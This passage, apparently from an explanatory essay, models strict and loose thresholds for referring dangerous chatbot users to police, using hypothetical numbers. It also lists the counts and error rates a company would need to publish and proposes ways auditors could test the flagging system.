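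Suppose a strict threshold requires concrete preparation, such as buying a weapon, and that half of the remaining dangerous users and 2% of the harmless ones meet it. Suppose a loose threshold requires only that the conversations as a whole suggest serious danger, and that 90% of the dangerous users and 40% of the harmless ones meet it. Once investigators know a user's name, they can sometimes find an innocent explanation, such as a published novel. Suppose they refer 90% of the dangerous users they identify and half of the harmless ones. Nobody has measured these percentages for a real company.

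| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People whose passages staff read | About 500,000 | About 500,000 |
| Dangerous users identified | 214 | 385 |
| Harmless users identified | 10 | 200 |
| Dangerous users referred | 193 | 347 |
| Harmless users referred | 5 | 100 |
| Dangerous users never referred, out of 500 | 307 | 153 |

The strict threshold is very good at protecting harmless users from the police, but it leaves most dangerous users unreported. Of the 307 dangerous users who go unreported, the software never flags 50, reviewers dismiss 22, 214 don't meet the threshold, and investigators wrongly clear 21. The company can still pause the accounts of the 214 below the threshold, make the chatbot more cautious with them, and review them again if they mention a weapon.

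Neither threshold affects how many people's passages staff read, because the reading comes first. To reduce that number, the company has to make its software flag fewer people. Suppose a higher cut-off for flagging produced 50,000 false flags but caught only 300 of the dangerous users. Staff would read passages from about 450,000 fewer people, but with the loose threshold they would refer about 231 dangerous users instead of 347.

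With the earlier, more realistic figure of 3,000 harmless users left after review, the strict threshold would lead to 30 mistaken referrals and the loose one to 600. Switching from strict to loose would still add 154 dangerous users, but it would add 570 harmless ones instead of 95. These estimates are probably optimistic, because most of the 3,000 would be people whose chats look alarming, and more than 2% of them might meet the strict threshold. A company therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong before it can choose a sensible threshold.

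### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders would need figures from every stage to judge such a system. OpenAI, as Rijo notes, hasn't listed the ones its first safety report will include. A useful report would contain at least these:

| Stage | Counts | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Accounts checked and flagged | Share of test cases missed; share of flags that reviewers dismiss |
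| Review | People whose conversations staff read | How often a second team disagrees |
| Action on accounts | Chats ended; accounts paused and banned | Share of appeals that succeed; share of banned users known to have returned |
| Alerts | Parents and contacts alerted | Share of alerts that turn out to be mistaken |
| Identification | Names requested, unlocked and refused | Share of identified users whom investigators later clear |
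| Referral | Referrals by country, agency and kind of danger | Share in which police find no danger; share with an unknown outcome |
| Aftermath | Users notified; records kept past the normal limit | Share of referrals the company later withdraws or corrects |
| Known attacks | Attackers who had used the service | The stage at which the company missed each one |

The company should also publish its threshold for identification and the dates of any changes to it. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a rise in referrals meant that users had become more dangerous or that the company had lowered its threshold. The company would need to group some counts, because reporting a single referral in a small country might identify the person.

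Dangerous users the software misses are the hardest to count. In the example, the software never flags roughly 499.5 million users, 50 of whom are dangerous. If auditors read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users, they would have about a 0.1% chance of finding even one of the 50, and would invade the privacy of thousands of harmless people.

Auditors could instead open test accounts and write as a person planning an attack might, then check how far each case gets before anyone contacts the police. They could also write as novelists and angry employees to measure how often the system wrongly flags people. Invented conversations may not resemble real ones, so auditors should also use conversations that become public through lawsuits, such as Van Rootselaar's. There are few of these, and a company could train its software to recognise them, so auditors would have to reword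 them or change details before each test.
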